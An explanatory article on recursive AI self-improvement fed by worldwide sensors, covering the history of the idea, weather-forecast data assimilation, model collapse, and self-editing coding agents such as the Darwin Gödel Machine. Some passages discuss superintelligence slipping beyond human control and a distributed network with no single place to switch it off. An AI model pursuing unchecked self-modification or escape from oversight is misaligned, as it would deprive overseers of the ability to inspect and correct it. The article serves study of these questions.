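# Recursive self-improvement through global sensor feedback, and the speed of AI takeoff

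## The scenario and where it came from

Recursive self-improvement through global sensor feedback is a hypothetical way for an artificial intelligence (AI) system to become more capable. The system takes in readings from instruments around the world, uses them to find where its program does badly, edits the program, tests the edit, and repeats. Suppose it forecasts floods. Gauges in thousands of rivers report water levels, and each morning the system compares those levels with its forecasts from the day before. It finds that its forecasts run late on snow-fed rivers, so it edits the part of its program that models snowmelt, runs the old and new versions side by side on fresh readings, and keeps whichever forecasts better. A human engineer could do the same. The loop becomes recursive when the system also improves the part of its program that writes and tests the edits, because each round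 then makes it better at the next.

Many parts of the scenario already exist. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found fragments of the loop in routine engineering use. Language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text, already revise their own output, train on data they generated, and rewrite the software around them. Nearly all of this work improves a system against a fixed outside standard, such as a set of software tests, and people usually audit the outcome. Chen and colleagues call this bounded self-refinement. They distinguish it from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the standard or the process that improves it, and nothing outside the system stays fixed. The open-ended kind is rare in the papers they collected, though they note that the leading companies' work is visible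 only where the companies publish it. Global sensor networks also exist, but a closed loop joining them to a self-rewriting system at world scale remains hypothetical, so the evidence about it has to come from its parts.

Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, a think tank that studies possible futures, included both sensor feedback and self-improvement in his definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). His paper *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, written when ChatGPT was new, sorts AI into three categories. Narrow AI, in which Glenn included the machine learning of the day, has one specific purpose per application. AGI would handle new problems roughly as people do, with goals that people set. It could search for information worldwide, telephone people and interview them, "use sensors and the Internet of Things (IoT) to learn", and continually rewrite its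 own code to become more intelligent. (The Internet of Things consists of machines and household objects that carry sensors and a network connection.) Artificial superintelligence would set its own goals, without human awareness or understanding. Glenn wrote that the step from AGI to superintelligence could come almost immediately, take years, or never happen.

Many people define AGI by what a system can do, usually by comparison with a human. Glenn's definition also covers how the system learns and improves, so it is the starting point here. It lists learning from sensors and editing code as separate items, with no requirement that sensor readings determine which edits are kept. The scenario adds that requirement, which accounts for most of the technical difficulty.

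Glenn has since revised this account. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, slides for a council of former presidents of the United Nations General Assembly, Glenn (2026) splits AGI into three stages. Early AGI equals or surpasses people across diverse cognitive tasks, and some say it has arrived. Middle AGI rewrites its own code and improves itself recursively, which he thinks could come in two to five years. Late AGI is the transition to a superintelligence beyond human control. The wording no longer mentions sensors, and rewriting code is now a later milestone instead of part of the definition of general intelligence. This seems better, since a system can be good at a wide range of tasks without being able to improve itself. Glenn gives no argument in the slides for the two-to-five-year figure, so it is best read as one forecaster's judgement.

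### Machines that design machines

The self-improving half of the scenario goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

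Good attached to that last sentence the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Retellings tend to drop this condition. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes it, but a recent survey, Ren, Chen and colleagues' *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), opens with the sentence and cuts it off just before the condition. Good also thought someone would probably build the machine within the twentieth century, which was wrong, but his guess that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry looks better today.

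A machine that surpasses people at everything intellectual would by definition surpass them at designing machines, but this does not guarantee a long run of improvements. Each generation might find the next one harder to design, and the gains could shrink towards nothing. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose *The Singularity* restates Good's argument as a series of machine generations, named the missing premise the proportionality thesis: a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, takes this to be the open question and sketches three answers. In a "fizzle", extra intelligence produces so little further intelligence that the process dies out. In a "combustion", AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, and no single system runs ahead. In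 an "explosion", one system uses its gains to improve itself further, quickly enough to leave everyone else behind. The most likely outcome depends on measured rates of return, which are the subject of later work on takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it).

Good's machine designs other machines. The popular name for a machine that works on itself, "seed AI", comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In his mailing-list post *Re: seed AI* (1999), he said he had invented the term, and he defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. He expected a young seed AI to be weak, and to have to begin with small parts of itself and simple measures of performance supplied by its programmers. Chen and colleagues found engineers doing something similar in 2026.

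Programs that alter themselves are older than the term "recursive self-improvement". Ren and colleagues trace several in a history that gives much of its space to the work of Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the coauthors. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, from the early 1980s, stored its own rules of thumb as pieces of code that it could change and test. It worked largely because its user kept reading the results and throwing out the bad rules. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, needs no human judge because it rewrites its code only after finding a mathematical proof that the rewrite will raise its expected success. The two designs differ in who or what determines whether a change is an improvement. In the sensor scenario, this is determined by measurements of the physical world.

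### Digital Gaia

Neither Good's argument nor Yudkowsky's definition mentions sensors. The idea that a worldwide network of instruments could matter to superhuman intelligence has a separate history, much of it in the work of Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer. His 1993 essay made "the Singularity" a common name for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. The essay deals mainly with AI and with closer links between people and computers, but Vinge adds in an aside that if networks reached far enough into everyday devices, it might seem as if all our artifacts had suddenly woken up.

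Vinge developed the aside over the next two decades. His *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, notes for a conference of systems programmers, describes small processors that sit inside ordinary objects and communicate with one another. Every object could identify and locate itself, and could pass messages to its neighbours and through them, in principle, around the world. By 2008 this path had a name, Digital Gaia, after the Greek earth goddess. Vinge's essay for a special issue of the magazine IEEE Spectrum, reproduced in edited form in Zorpette and Horgan's *The Singularity* (2008), describes it as a network of embedded microprocessors effective enough to count as a superhuman being. He wrote that it would exceed human intelligence and be nothing like it. Vinge's *The Technological Singularity* (2010), the notes for another talk, describes networked sensors, effectors (devices that act on the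 world, such as valves or motors) and logic spread through our surroundings and our bodies, and calls this a credible path to the Singularity.

Digital Gaia is a different path from Good's, and Vinge himself kept them apart. In the reading list of *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he puts Good's paper under the success of AI research and gives fine-grained distributed systems a separate entry. Glenn's definition describes a system that gets data from sensors. If someone unplugged half of the world's gauges, that system would still exist, but with less information. In Digital Gaia, the network itself is the intelligence. It has no central machine, so there is no obvious file of source code for it to edit and no single place to switch it off. Vinge's notes describe a great many objects that sense, compute and act, but they contain little about how such a network would get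 better at anything and leave out the improvement loop.

The scenario therefore combines a loop like the one Good and Yudkowsky described with instruments similar to those in Vinge's network, though Glenn cites none of the three for his definition. He comes close to Vinge in the darkest future he sketches in the same paper, where superintelligence emerges unnoticed from the combined traffic of people on the web, the Internet of Things and many separate AGIs. Vinge expected the different paths to superintelligence to develop together and affect one another, so the line between a system with sensors and a network that thinks may blur in practice. The distinction still matters for control, because an operator can inspect and test a changed version of a particular system before adopting it but has no such opportunity with a diffuse network.

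### What "its own code" can mean

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what exactly the "self" in self-improvement is. The question is partly practical, because an AI system has several parts that a person might call its code, and changing one is very different from changing another.

Most current AI systems are built around a model, which is a trained neural network. A neural network is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion weights. Training sets the weights. A program gives the network examples or tasks, measures how far its answers fall short, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. After training, the weights usually stay fixed while people use the model.

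Chen and colleagues call a model an agent only if it runs in a loop, where it observes something, acts, observes the result and continues until a stopping condition applies. The harness is all the software around the model that makes this possible: its standing instructions, the tools it may use, its memory, and the code that controls what happens next. Ren and colleagues call the harness a "scaffold".

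Feedback is information about results that helps to choose or judge the next change. A river gauge reading of 4.2 metres becomes feedback when the system compares it with a forecast of 3.6 metres and treats the difference as an error. A candidate is a changed version of the system that has not yet been evaluated using such feedback.

When people report that an AI has rewritten its own code, they often mean the harness, which is ordinary text and program code. An agent can change a line and run the result within minutes, and it can restore the old version just as easily. In the flood example, the system might add a tool that looks up snow depth. *Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey of robots that work as agents, counts changes to agent code, tools and the revision procedure itself as recursive self-improvement even when the weights stay fixed, provided that the system then uses the revised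 parts to make or judge further revisions. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) assumes that any given set of weights has a maximum performance that no harness can raise. The assumption is plausible, but it doesn't establish how high that maximum is, and the same paper warns against treating frozen weights as proof that a system's growth will level off soon.

The training program is the code that produces the weights. It includes the learning algorithm and normally runs before anyone uses the model. When a model edits this program, only the next model trained with it benefits, so this is the modern activity closest to Good's machine designing its successor. Testing an edit is slow and expensive because it requires a new training run. Researchers have begun to measure this skill. *NeoHorse-1* (2026) describes a benchmark, AI4AI-Bench, that checks whether agents can change training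 algorithms so that later runs inherit the improvement.

The weights are a long list of numbers rather than ordinary code, and nobody can pick out the one that makes the forecasts late on snow-fed rivers. Some researchers study networks that learn to modify their own weights directly, but a system that "rewrites its weights" today generally gathers data or scores from its own attempts and runs a training program on itself. Ren and colleagues describe this kind of training as slower than changing the harness, but with gains that last longer and carry over to more tasks. *SIA* (2026) combines the two methods, first letting an agent revise its harness until the revisions settle down and then updating the weights.

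Glenn does not specify which of these he means in his definition. He probably meant more than the harness, because his proposed safeguards for AGI include a log of changes to the neural network, similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. The choice affects what would count as the scenario coming true. For example, a flood model might retrain every night on that day's readings from gauges all over the world, so that its weights change daily. Under the looser usage in *NeoHorse-1*, where a system need only use experience repeatedly to improve its model, it might already qualify. But the program that does the retraining stays the same. *Agentic Robotics* rightly separates this case from recursive self-improvement, because the forecasts may keep getting better without the system getting any better at improving them.

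## What a worldwide sensor network can teach an AI system

Weather forecasting is the most mature worldwide feedback loop between instruments and predictions. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, forecasts the weather for the whole globe several times a day and starts checking each forecast's accuracy within hours. ECMWF's official web page *Observations* lists an intake of about 800 million observations a day, of which around 60 million are available for forecasting after quality control. The vast majority come from satellites. NCEP's *February 2026 GDAS Data Dumps (Received)* (2026), a count by the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction, lists only about 839,000 non-satellite reports a day, 592,000 of them from aircraft.

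### From instrument to lesson

Sensors often measure a different physical signal from the one forecasters want. Satellites, for example, measure radiation rather than air temperature. *From space to forecast*, by Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, explains that each gas absorbs and emits radiation in its own pattern of wavelengths, so software can calculate the temperature and humidity of the air from the radiation measured.

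Space agencies calibrate the measurements before sending them on. NWP SAF's *Data Timeliness*, from a European programme that monitors satellite data, defines the delay as the time between an observation and its entry into the data bank. For images from geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, the delay can be about an hour. Combining all the data into one picture of the atmosphere takes longer. ECMWF delivers its midnight picture at 05:40 and makes a new one only every six hours. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the latest available picture is always between 6 and 12 hours old.

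Forecasters also have to catch bad readings. An instrument can go wrong without going silent, by sending plausible numbers that are all slightly off. In autumn 2025 ECMWF stopped using radiation measurements from the Arctic Weather Satellite after their errors shifted unexpectedly. (Deliberately false readings are a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

The next step is data assimilation, in which forecasters combine the new readings with what the previous forecast predicted for the same time. They need the forecast because, as Dance (2025) points out, even tens of millions of observations a day cannot describe the weather at every point on the globe. For a single temperature at a single place, the calculation is short:

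best estimate = forecast + K × (reading − forecast)

K = forecast error variance / (forecast error variance + reading error variance)

Error variance here means the average squared error. Suppose the forecast was 10°C with an error variance of 3, and a thermometer reads 14°C with an error variance of 1. Then K is 3/4 and the best estimate is 13°C, which is closer to the thermometer reading because the thermometer is more reliable. The estimate's error variance is 0.75, lower than that of the forecast or the thermometer alone.

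ECMWF does this for the whole atmosphere at once, using a method called 4D-Var that it adopted in 1997. 4D-Var searches for the starting state from which a physics-based forecast best fits both the earlier forecast and all the readings over a period of hours. A reading in one place can therefore correct the estimate for a place with no instrument. The method matters as much as the data. Before the mid-1990s, most centres first turned satellite measurements into rough temperature profiles, and according to an ECMWF history, adding these profiles had at best a neutral effect on forecasts.

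When a reading and a forecast disagree, the error may be in the estimate of current weather, the forecasting program or the instrument. Assimilation corrects the estimate automatically, while people revise the program much more slowly. People also test whether a type of observation is worth having by running forecasts with and without it, as Modigliani and colleagues describe, much like the side-by-side test in the flood example. Sometimes comparing readings with forecasts also helps correct the instrument. Within days of engineers switching on EarthCARE, a European-Japanese satellite with a cloud radar, ECMWF began comparing its measurements with simulated ones, and the results helped the satellite's operators calibrate it.

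The daily loop mostly collects information about the current weather. This information is out of date within days and does not improve the forecasting program itself.

### Models that learn from the readings

The first successful AI weather models learned from reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather produced by data assimilation, so they picked up the older system's errors. They also missed most of the available observations, because the standard reanalysis assimilates less than 5% of them, according to *AI-Direct Observation Prediction*, a set of ECMWF slides by Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026).

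ECMWF's experimental GraphDOP learns from observations alone. During training, it receives twelve hours of readings and predicts those of the next twelve, and its weights are adjusted to reduce the errors. In *AI-DOP*, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026) tested it on June 2022 against ECMWF's physics-based model at the same resolution. In the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, GraphDOP's typical error for air temperature two metres above the ground started at 1.8°C, against 2.4°C for the physics model, but its lead was gone by day four. GraphDOP stayed ahead for all ten days on wind near the ground, but the physics model pulled ahead in the upper air after about a day. The test covered a summer month, and GraphDOP's errors are larger in winter. A prototype that runs daily delivers a forecast ten minutes after the last observation it accepts.

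Other groups have got similar results. *Huracan* (2025), from Microsoft, describes a global system that forecasts from observations and is about as accurate as ECMWF's main physics-based ensemble, a set of parallel forecasts. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes ObsCast, a regional system built with no data from physics models. Over the United States, its near-ground forecasts mostly beat the operational ones for up to 18 hours ahead. At longer range it did badly along the northern border, probably because it had too little information about the weather coming in from Canada.

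Google's WeatherNext 3, the most advanced system in regular use, combines ECMWF's estimate of the atmosphere's current state with fresh satellite images and issues a new forecast every hour. Its current version was trained on data up to 30 June 2026, so newer readings change its forecasts but not its weights.

There is probably a good deal left to learn. The ECMWF slides cite an estimate that better forecasting models could extend useful forecasts by one or two days, and better knowledge of the starting weather by four or five. But *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) warns that systems that depend entirely on readings would be vulnerable to interruptions, calibration changes and upgrades in the network. GraphDOP's developers list the loss of an instrument among the problems they are still working on.

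### What sensors add to text and self-generated data

A language model learns mostly from what people chose to write down. Sensors supply facts that nobody has written down, such as the level of a river this morning. They also supply data that the model did not generate, and people have long argued about how much this matters.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) took a small language model, trained it further on a standard collection of real text, and had it generate an artificial collection of the same size. They trained the next model on that, and so on for nine generations. They scored each model by its perplexity on real text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word. The first model scored 34. When later generations were trained without any real text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation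 was also given a random 10% of the original text, the damage was minor.

Model collapse is the decline that occurs when models learn from the output of earlier models, and rare events disappear first. Suppose floods occur on one day in a thousand and a model generates 500 days of artificial weather. The chance that those days include no flood is 61%. If they don't include one, a successor trained only on them gets no evidence that floods exist, and neither does any model trained only on the successor's output.

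The main reply, by Gerstgrasser and colleagues in the same year, was that people do not usually throw the old data away. If each generation adds its output to a growing pool that still contains the real data, the degradation stays within a limit. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied a simple case where the model is a bell curve. Each round adds a batch of real and generated points to the pool, and the model is refitted without knowing which are which. They proved that the fitted curve eventually converges to the true one if a fixed share of each batch, however small, is fresh real data. Learning is about as fast as with purely real data when less than half of each batch is generated, but slows down above that. Their equations imply that with 90% generated data, halving the squared error eventually requires multiplying the total number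 of rounds by about 32, compared with 2 for purely real data.

Other results are less encouraging. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that avoiding collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. The results are less contradictory than they look, because an error can stay bounded, or even shrink eventually to zero, while extra data helps very little at any practical dataset size. All the proofs concern simplified models, so I would not apply their exact thresholds to a large language model.

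They also assume that nobody checks the generated data, but developers often keep only the output that passes some test, such as a program that runs correctly. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of signal environment-grounded feedback, and notes that models which correct themselves without outside evidence can get worse. A computer can provide that evidence for code, but checking a claim about a river requires measuring the river.

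Weather models show that generated data can be useful when measurements constrain it. ObsCast's forecasting half trains on maps generated by its other half, which was trained on data from real stations. Rasp and colleagues found large errors in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. They added 2,000 artificial stations an hour, with values from existing weather analyses. The errors there shrank greatly, and accuracy did not fall at real stations held out of training.

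### Why a billion sensors can be worth a hundred

Averaging readings from many sensors reduces only the error that differs from one sensor to the next, so a system with a thousand times more sensors will not necessarily know a thousand times more.

Suppose n sensors measure the same quantity. Each has error variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation c, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of the average is the sum of n individual variances and n(n − 1) shared terms, divided by n²:

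[n × s² + n(n − 1) × c × s²] / n² = s² × (c + (1 − c)/n)

As n grows, (1 − c)/n shrinks towards zero but c stays the same, so the variance can never fall below c × s², which is what 1/c fully independent sensors would give. For c = 0.01, a correlation that would be easy to overlook, no number of sensors can do better than 100 independent ones.

| Sensors (c = 0.01) | Independent sensors that would do as well |
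|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 99 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 100 |

Small correlations between errors are hard to avoid. Thermometers from one factory may share a calibration error, those in cities sit near warm buildings, and a mistake in the software that processes a satellite's data affects every reading from it. The formula assumes a plain average and the same correlation for every pair, so real networks will differ. Forecasters can also estimate a shared error and subtract it if they have independent measurements to compare with, so adding a few instruments of a different kind can help more than adding a million copies of an existing one. This is one reason ECMWF still relies on balloons, buoys and weather stations, which help detect errors in the far more numerous satellite data.

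Extra sensors are much more useful when they measure something new. WeatherNext 3 learned from about 5,000 airport stations and 15,000 others, the latter mainly in Europe and North America. One more station in Germany would add little, whereas one in the high Andes would fill a gap. Measuring a new quantity can also help more than adding sensors of the same kind. ECMWF's tests show that forecasts still need more wind measurements, which extra thermometers would not provide.

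A network that covers more places also records more rare events. If a certain kind of flood hits any given place once in a hundred years on average, one gauge will record about one a century, while 10,000 gauges will record about a hundred a year. Neighbouring gauges will often record the same storm, so the number of separate events is smaller. Still, a model that learns from its own output loses information about rare events first, and a wide network is one of the few ways to collect examples of them quickly.

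### Watching and intervening

Even with perfect coverage, passive readings would show which events occur together but not which ones cause others. In a hypothetical low-lying city, heavy rain falls on 20% of days. Operators run drainage pumps on 90% of rainy days and, for maintenance, on 10% of dry ones. On rainy days, the streets flood 80% of the time with the pumps off and 40% with them on. On dry days, they never flood.

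A system that only watches the pumps and the streets will find flooding on 28% of days when the pumps run and 2% of days when they do not. These figures are sound for predicting floods, but using them to decide whether to run the pumps would be disastrous, because the pumps halve the risk. Statisticians use different notation for prediction and action. P(flood | pumps on) is the chance of a flood on days when the pumps happen to be on, here 28%. P(flood | do(pumps on)) is the chance if someone switches them on regardless of the weather, here 8%, compared with 16% if someone keeps them off.

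A rain gauge would fix the problem in this example, because the system could then compare rainy days with other rainy days. So more sensors can help the system learn about causes too, but only if they measure the right thing and the system has some reason to take it into account. Deciding by coin toss when to run the pumps would give the right answer even if nobody had thought of rain, because the toss breaks the link between the pumps and everything else that affects flooding. A system that can act therefore learns things that a system with the same sensors but no way of acting may never learn.

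Weather forecasting works without experiments on the atmosphere because it mostly predicts what will happen if nobody interferes. Physics-based models also contain laws that scientists established partly in laboratories. GraphDOP has no such laws built in. It reproduces some known relationships between pressure and wind, but it learned them from a record of ordinary weather, which is weak evidence about how the atmosphere would respond to a new intervention.

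There is an important exception for a self-improving system, because editing its own code is an intervention. If the old and new versions run on the same readings, the edit is the only difference between them, so any improvement in the forecasts must come from it. A system with no pumps, valves or motors can therefore find out what improves its forecasts, but not what would keep the streets dry. To learn that, it needs to act, perhaps through robots or vehicles, or to have people act for it. A simulator is cheaper and safer, and Ren and colleagues count simulated environments as a source of experience alongside real ones. But the system can learn from a simulator only what its makers built in or what came from the data behind it.

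### Who owns the instruments

No single organization owns the global weather network. Space agencies and weather services such as EUMETSAT in Europe, NOAA and NASA in the United States, and the China Meteorological Administration run most of the satellites. National weather services run many of the ground stations, and airlines and shipping companies supply readings from their planes and ships. Private firms now also sell data. In September 2025 ECMWF began receiving more measurements from two of them, Spire and PlanetIQ, because NOAA had ordered them. Countries share data despite political differences. ECMWF's *New observations April – June 2026* lists infrared data from a Chinese satellite among the additions.

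Countries have a strong reason to share weather data, since a forecast for next week anywhere depends on today's weather everywhere. Few owners of other sensors gain as much from sharing. Electricity companies own the meters on their grids, carmakers control much of the data from their cars, hospitals hold readings from patients, and armed forces keep their radar data to themselves. Each has commercial, legal or security reasons to refuse, and there is no exchange like the one for weather through which a single AI system could get all their data.

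Even with permission, someone has to work out what each new instrument measures, how it fails and how its readings relate to those of other instruments. EarthCARE went into orbit in May 2024, but ECMWF's forecasts did not begin using data from its cloud radar until June 2026.

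## How a program rewrites itself and keeps what works

A river gauge can show that a forecast was wrong, but something still has to turn the error into a change in the code. The systems that have gone furthest in changing their own code are coding agents, which fix bugs and add features in other people's software. An agent's harness is software too, so the same skills let it work on itself. These agents learn from software tests instead of sensors (the next section covers robots and other systems that rewrite code from physical measurements), but the improvement loop is much the same:

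```
archive = [starting version and its score]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent = choose(archive)
    candidate = edit(parent)
    if candidate runs:
        score = test(candidate)
        if accept(candidate, score):
            add candidate and score to archive
return the best version in archive
```

In the flood example, the archive holds a single version, and a candidate replaces it only if it forecasts better. This rule is simple, but the loop can get stuck. If two edits help only in combination, the loop will reject whichever one it tries first.

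### Proof or trial

The strictest way to accept a change is to demand a proof that it helps. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program with one part that works on its task and another that searches for proofs. It starts with axioms, which are formal statements about its hardware, its own code, its environment and the rewards it can earn. Its utility is the total reward r it can expect from the present time t until the end of its life at time T:

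utility = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

E stands for the expected value. The proof searcher tries possible rewrites together with possible proofs. When it finds a valid proof that making a rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code unchanged, the program makes the rewrite, which may also replace the proof searcher.

If the machine keeps its current code, it can still search further and make a better rewrite later. A proof that the rewrite beats keeping the code therefore also shows that waiting is not worthwhile. Schmidhuber used this to prove that every rewrite the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms, resources and initial proof search method. The machine cannot get stuck the way the simple loop can.

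But the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove. Some of these will always exist, because the logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A much bigger problem in practice is that nobody knows how to prove in advance whether even an obvious-looking improvement will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent, which can confuse the agent if the tool was designed for a different setup. A flood forecaster would also need axioms about rivers, and if those were wrong, it could make a harmful edit based on a valid proof.

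Zhang and colleagues' system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, replaces the proof with a test. It begins with one simple agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from Anthropic. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing files and overwriting them whole. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. A second model, OpenAI's o1, usually reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code. The new agent then attempts 10 tasks, mainly to check that it still works, and 50 more if it does well enough. Every new agent that can still edit code goes into the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

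The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

[1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5)))] × [1 / (1 + number of working children)]

An agent that solves 20% of its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.047, almost the same as the 0.050 for an agent that solves 50% and has nine children. The rule favours high scorers, but the program still keeps returning to versions it has hardly explored.

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in open-source Python projects, each with hidden tests that check the solution. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were sensible, ordinary engineering. For example, the agent became able to view and replace parts of a file, and it began making several attempts at a task and having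 a model pick the best one.

The archive seems to have mattered a great deal. Two of the edits leading to the final agent lowered the score at first, so a loop that kept only improvements would have discarded them. The score reached only 23.0% when Zhang and colleagues always edited the latest working version, and 39.7% when they always edited the highest-scoring one.

The underlying models' weights, the test tasks, the instructions for o1 and the rules for choosing parents all stayed fixed. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing a single candidate on 60 tasks cost around $350, so testing probably accounted for much of the cost.

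### Why the best version may be a poor parent

The score measures how well an agent fixes other people's software, but a good parent is one whose descendants do well. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's score often doesn't match how well its descendants do. The system therefore judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. It divides the number of tasks the clade's members have passed by the number they have attempted.

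Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its two children solve 21 each. Agent B solves only 24, but its children solve 30 and 33. A has the higher individual score, 50% against 40%. But B's clade, which here means B and its children, solves 87 out of 180, or 48%, while A's solves 72 out of 180, or 40%, so B is probably the better agent to edit next. The system adds some randomness to this choice so that clades with few test results can still be chosen. It also tests agents one task at a time, so it can drop a bad candidate without running the full set.

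Wang and colleagues tested whether an agent's clade score predicts the best score its descendants later reached, leaving out the most closely related test results to avoid circularity. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.78 for clade scores, 0.28 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's measure, and 0.44 for that of the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), an earlier system that edits its best version so far. These figures give more weight to agents with more tests. Without the weighting, the correlations are much closer, at 0.51, 0.41 and 0.44 respectively.

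The final scores are also closer than they look. All three systems started from the same agent, which solved 40% of the 60 tasks, and had a budget of 800 individual tests. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. SICA reached 50.0% but kept running into errors after 360 tests. The difference in computing time is more convincing, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a later system that reached 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks, but it used a different model, so the improvement may have little to do with how it chooses parents.

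### Editing the editor

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at editing itself, because its own program is code. But an agent that gets better at another kind of task, such as writing poetry, has not learned anything about modifying its program. The agent also cannot change the step that diagnoses its failures, which people wrote for coding.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions by combining two agents in one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent edits the program, including its own part. The meta agent starts out very simple. It gets the location of the code, the results so far, the number of rounds left, and an instruction to change any part of the code.

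Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 100 rounds on two tasks at once and repeated the experiment five times. One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write reward functions, which are formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot's movements while it learns. On test problems not used during those rounds, the median score rose from 0.0 to 0.710 for paper review and from 0.060 to 0.372 for robot rewards. An existing reviewing agent scored 0.630, and a standard reward function scored 0.348. The starting zero for paper review is misleading because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format, and some of the gain came from fixing that.

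The more interesting changes were to the meta agent. It wrote code to track scores across rounds and began keeping notes. In one note, it wrote that version 55 reviewed papers most accurately but rejected too many, while version 64 was better balanced, and it suggested combining the two. The models' weights, the tasks, the scoring and (in the main experiments) the method of choosing parents stayed fixed.

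### Whether failures steer the edits

The best score can rise without the system learning from its mistakes. Even if edits were as likely to do harm as good, some candidates would score higher by luck. The loop would select them more often as parents, so the best score would rise.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) uses the Darwin Gödel Machine's public logs to test whether reading about a failure steers the edit. When the system gives o1 a failed task to read, it picks the task at random from the parent's failures. If the reading steers the edit, the candidate should solve that task more often than the others its parent failed.

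He found no sign of this. Of 145 edits, 12 fixed the failure that had prompted them, compared with 16.4 expected if the choice of failure made no difference. He calculated that the test had an 89% chance of detecting an eight-point increase in the repair rate, so a large effect is unlikely. On SWE-bench, a typical edit fixed about seven tasks and broke about six. He then simulated runs in which the edits had an average effect of zero but varied as much as the real ones. The best score in a typical simulated run was 51%, compared with 50% in the real run.

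This shows that selection among undirected edits could have produced the rise, but it doesn't show that it did, because He took the amount of variation from the same runs. An edit that helps equally with every failure would also look undirected, and o1 was asked for general improvements. Early in the SWE-bench run, three different failures led to the same proposal, which was to let the agent change a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. That may well have been a good idea whichever failure prompted it.

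In other experiments, He showed the editor the failure directly. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered 180 questions using written instructions. It then read one question it had got wrong, along with the correct answer, and revised the instructions. Of 27 working revisions, 14 led the model to answer that question correctly, compared with 7.6 expected by chance. But the overall score fell by an average of 19 points, largely because many revisions changed a line about the length and format of answers. When He had planted bad rules in the instructions, such as rounding arithmetic results to the nearest ten, the revisions raised the score by 5.4 points.

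A second study, with its analysis planned in advance, compared using the failed question itself as feedback with using a different failure from the same category. Using the failed question itself raised the repair rate by 20 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and by 6.7 points for Phi-4-mini, another small model, though the smaller increase could have been chance. On questions not used in editing, the gains came mostly where many failures shared a cause that the editor could fix.

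The late forecasts on snow-fed rivers are a favourable case of this kind because a single error in the snowmelt code causes many of them. If each had a different cause, the forecaster would learn much less from reading about one. Still, He studied only one full-scale system and two small models, and stronger models may make better use of the same information.

### The frozen-copy test

To count as recursive, a loop must also improve the improver, the part of the system that writes the edits. The direct test is to compare the changed improver with a frozen copy of the old one, giving both the same starting agent, the same tasks and the same budget. Write G(I, A, B) for the increase in score that improver I achieves from agent A with budget B. The new improver passes if

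G(new, A, B) > G(old, A, B)

Both improvers need to start from the same agent, because otherwise the new one would get credit for work already done. They also need the same budget, or the new one might win simply by trying more edits.

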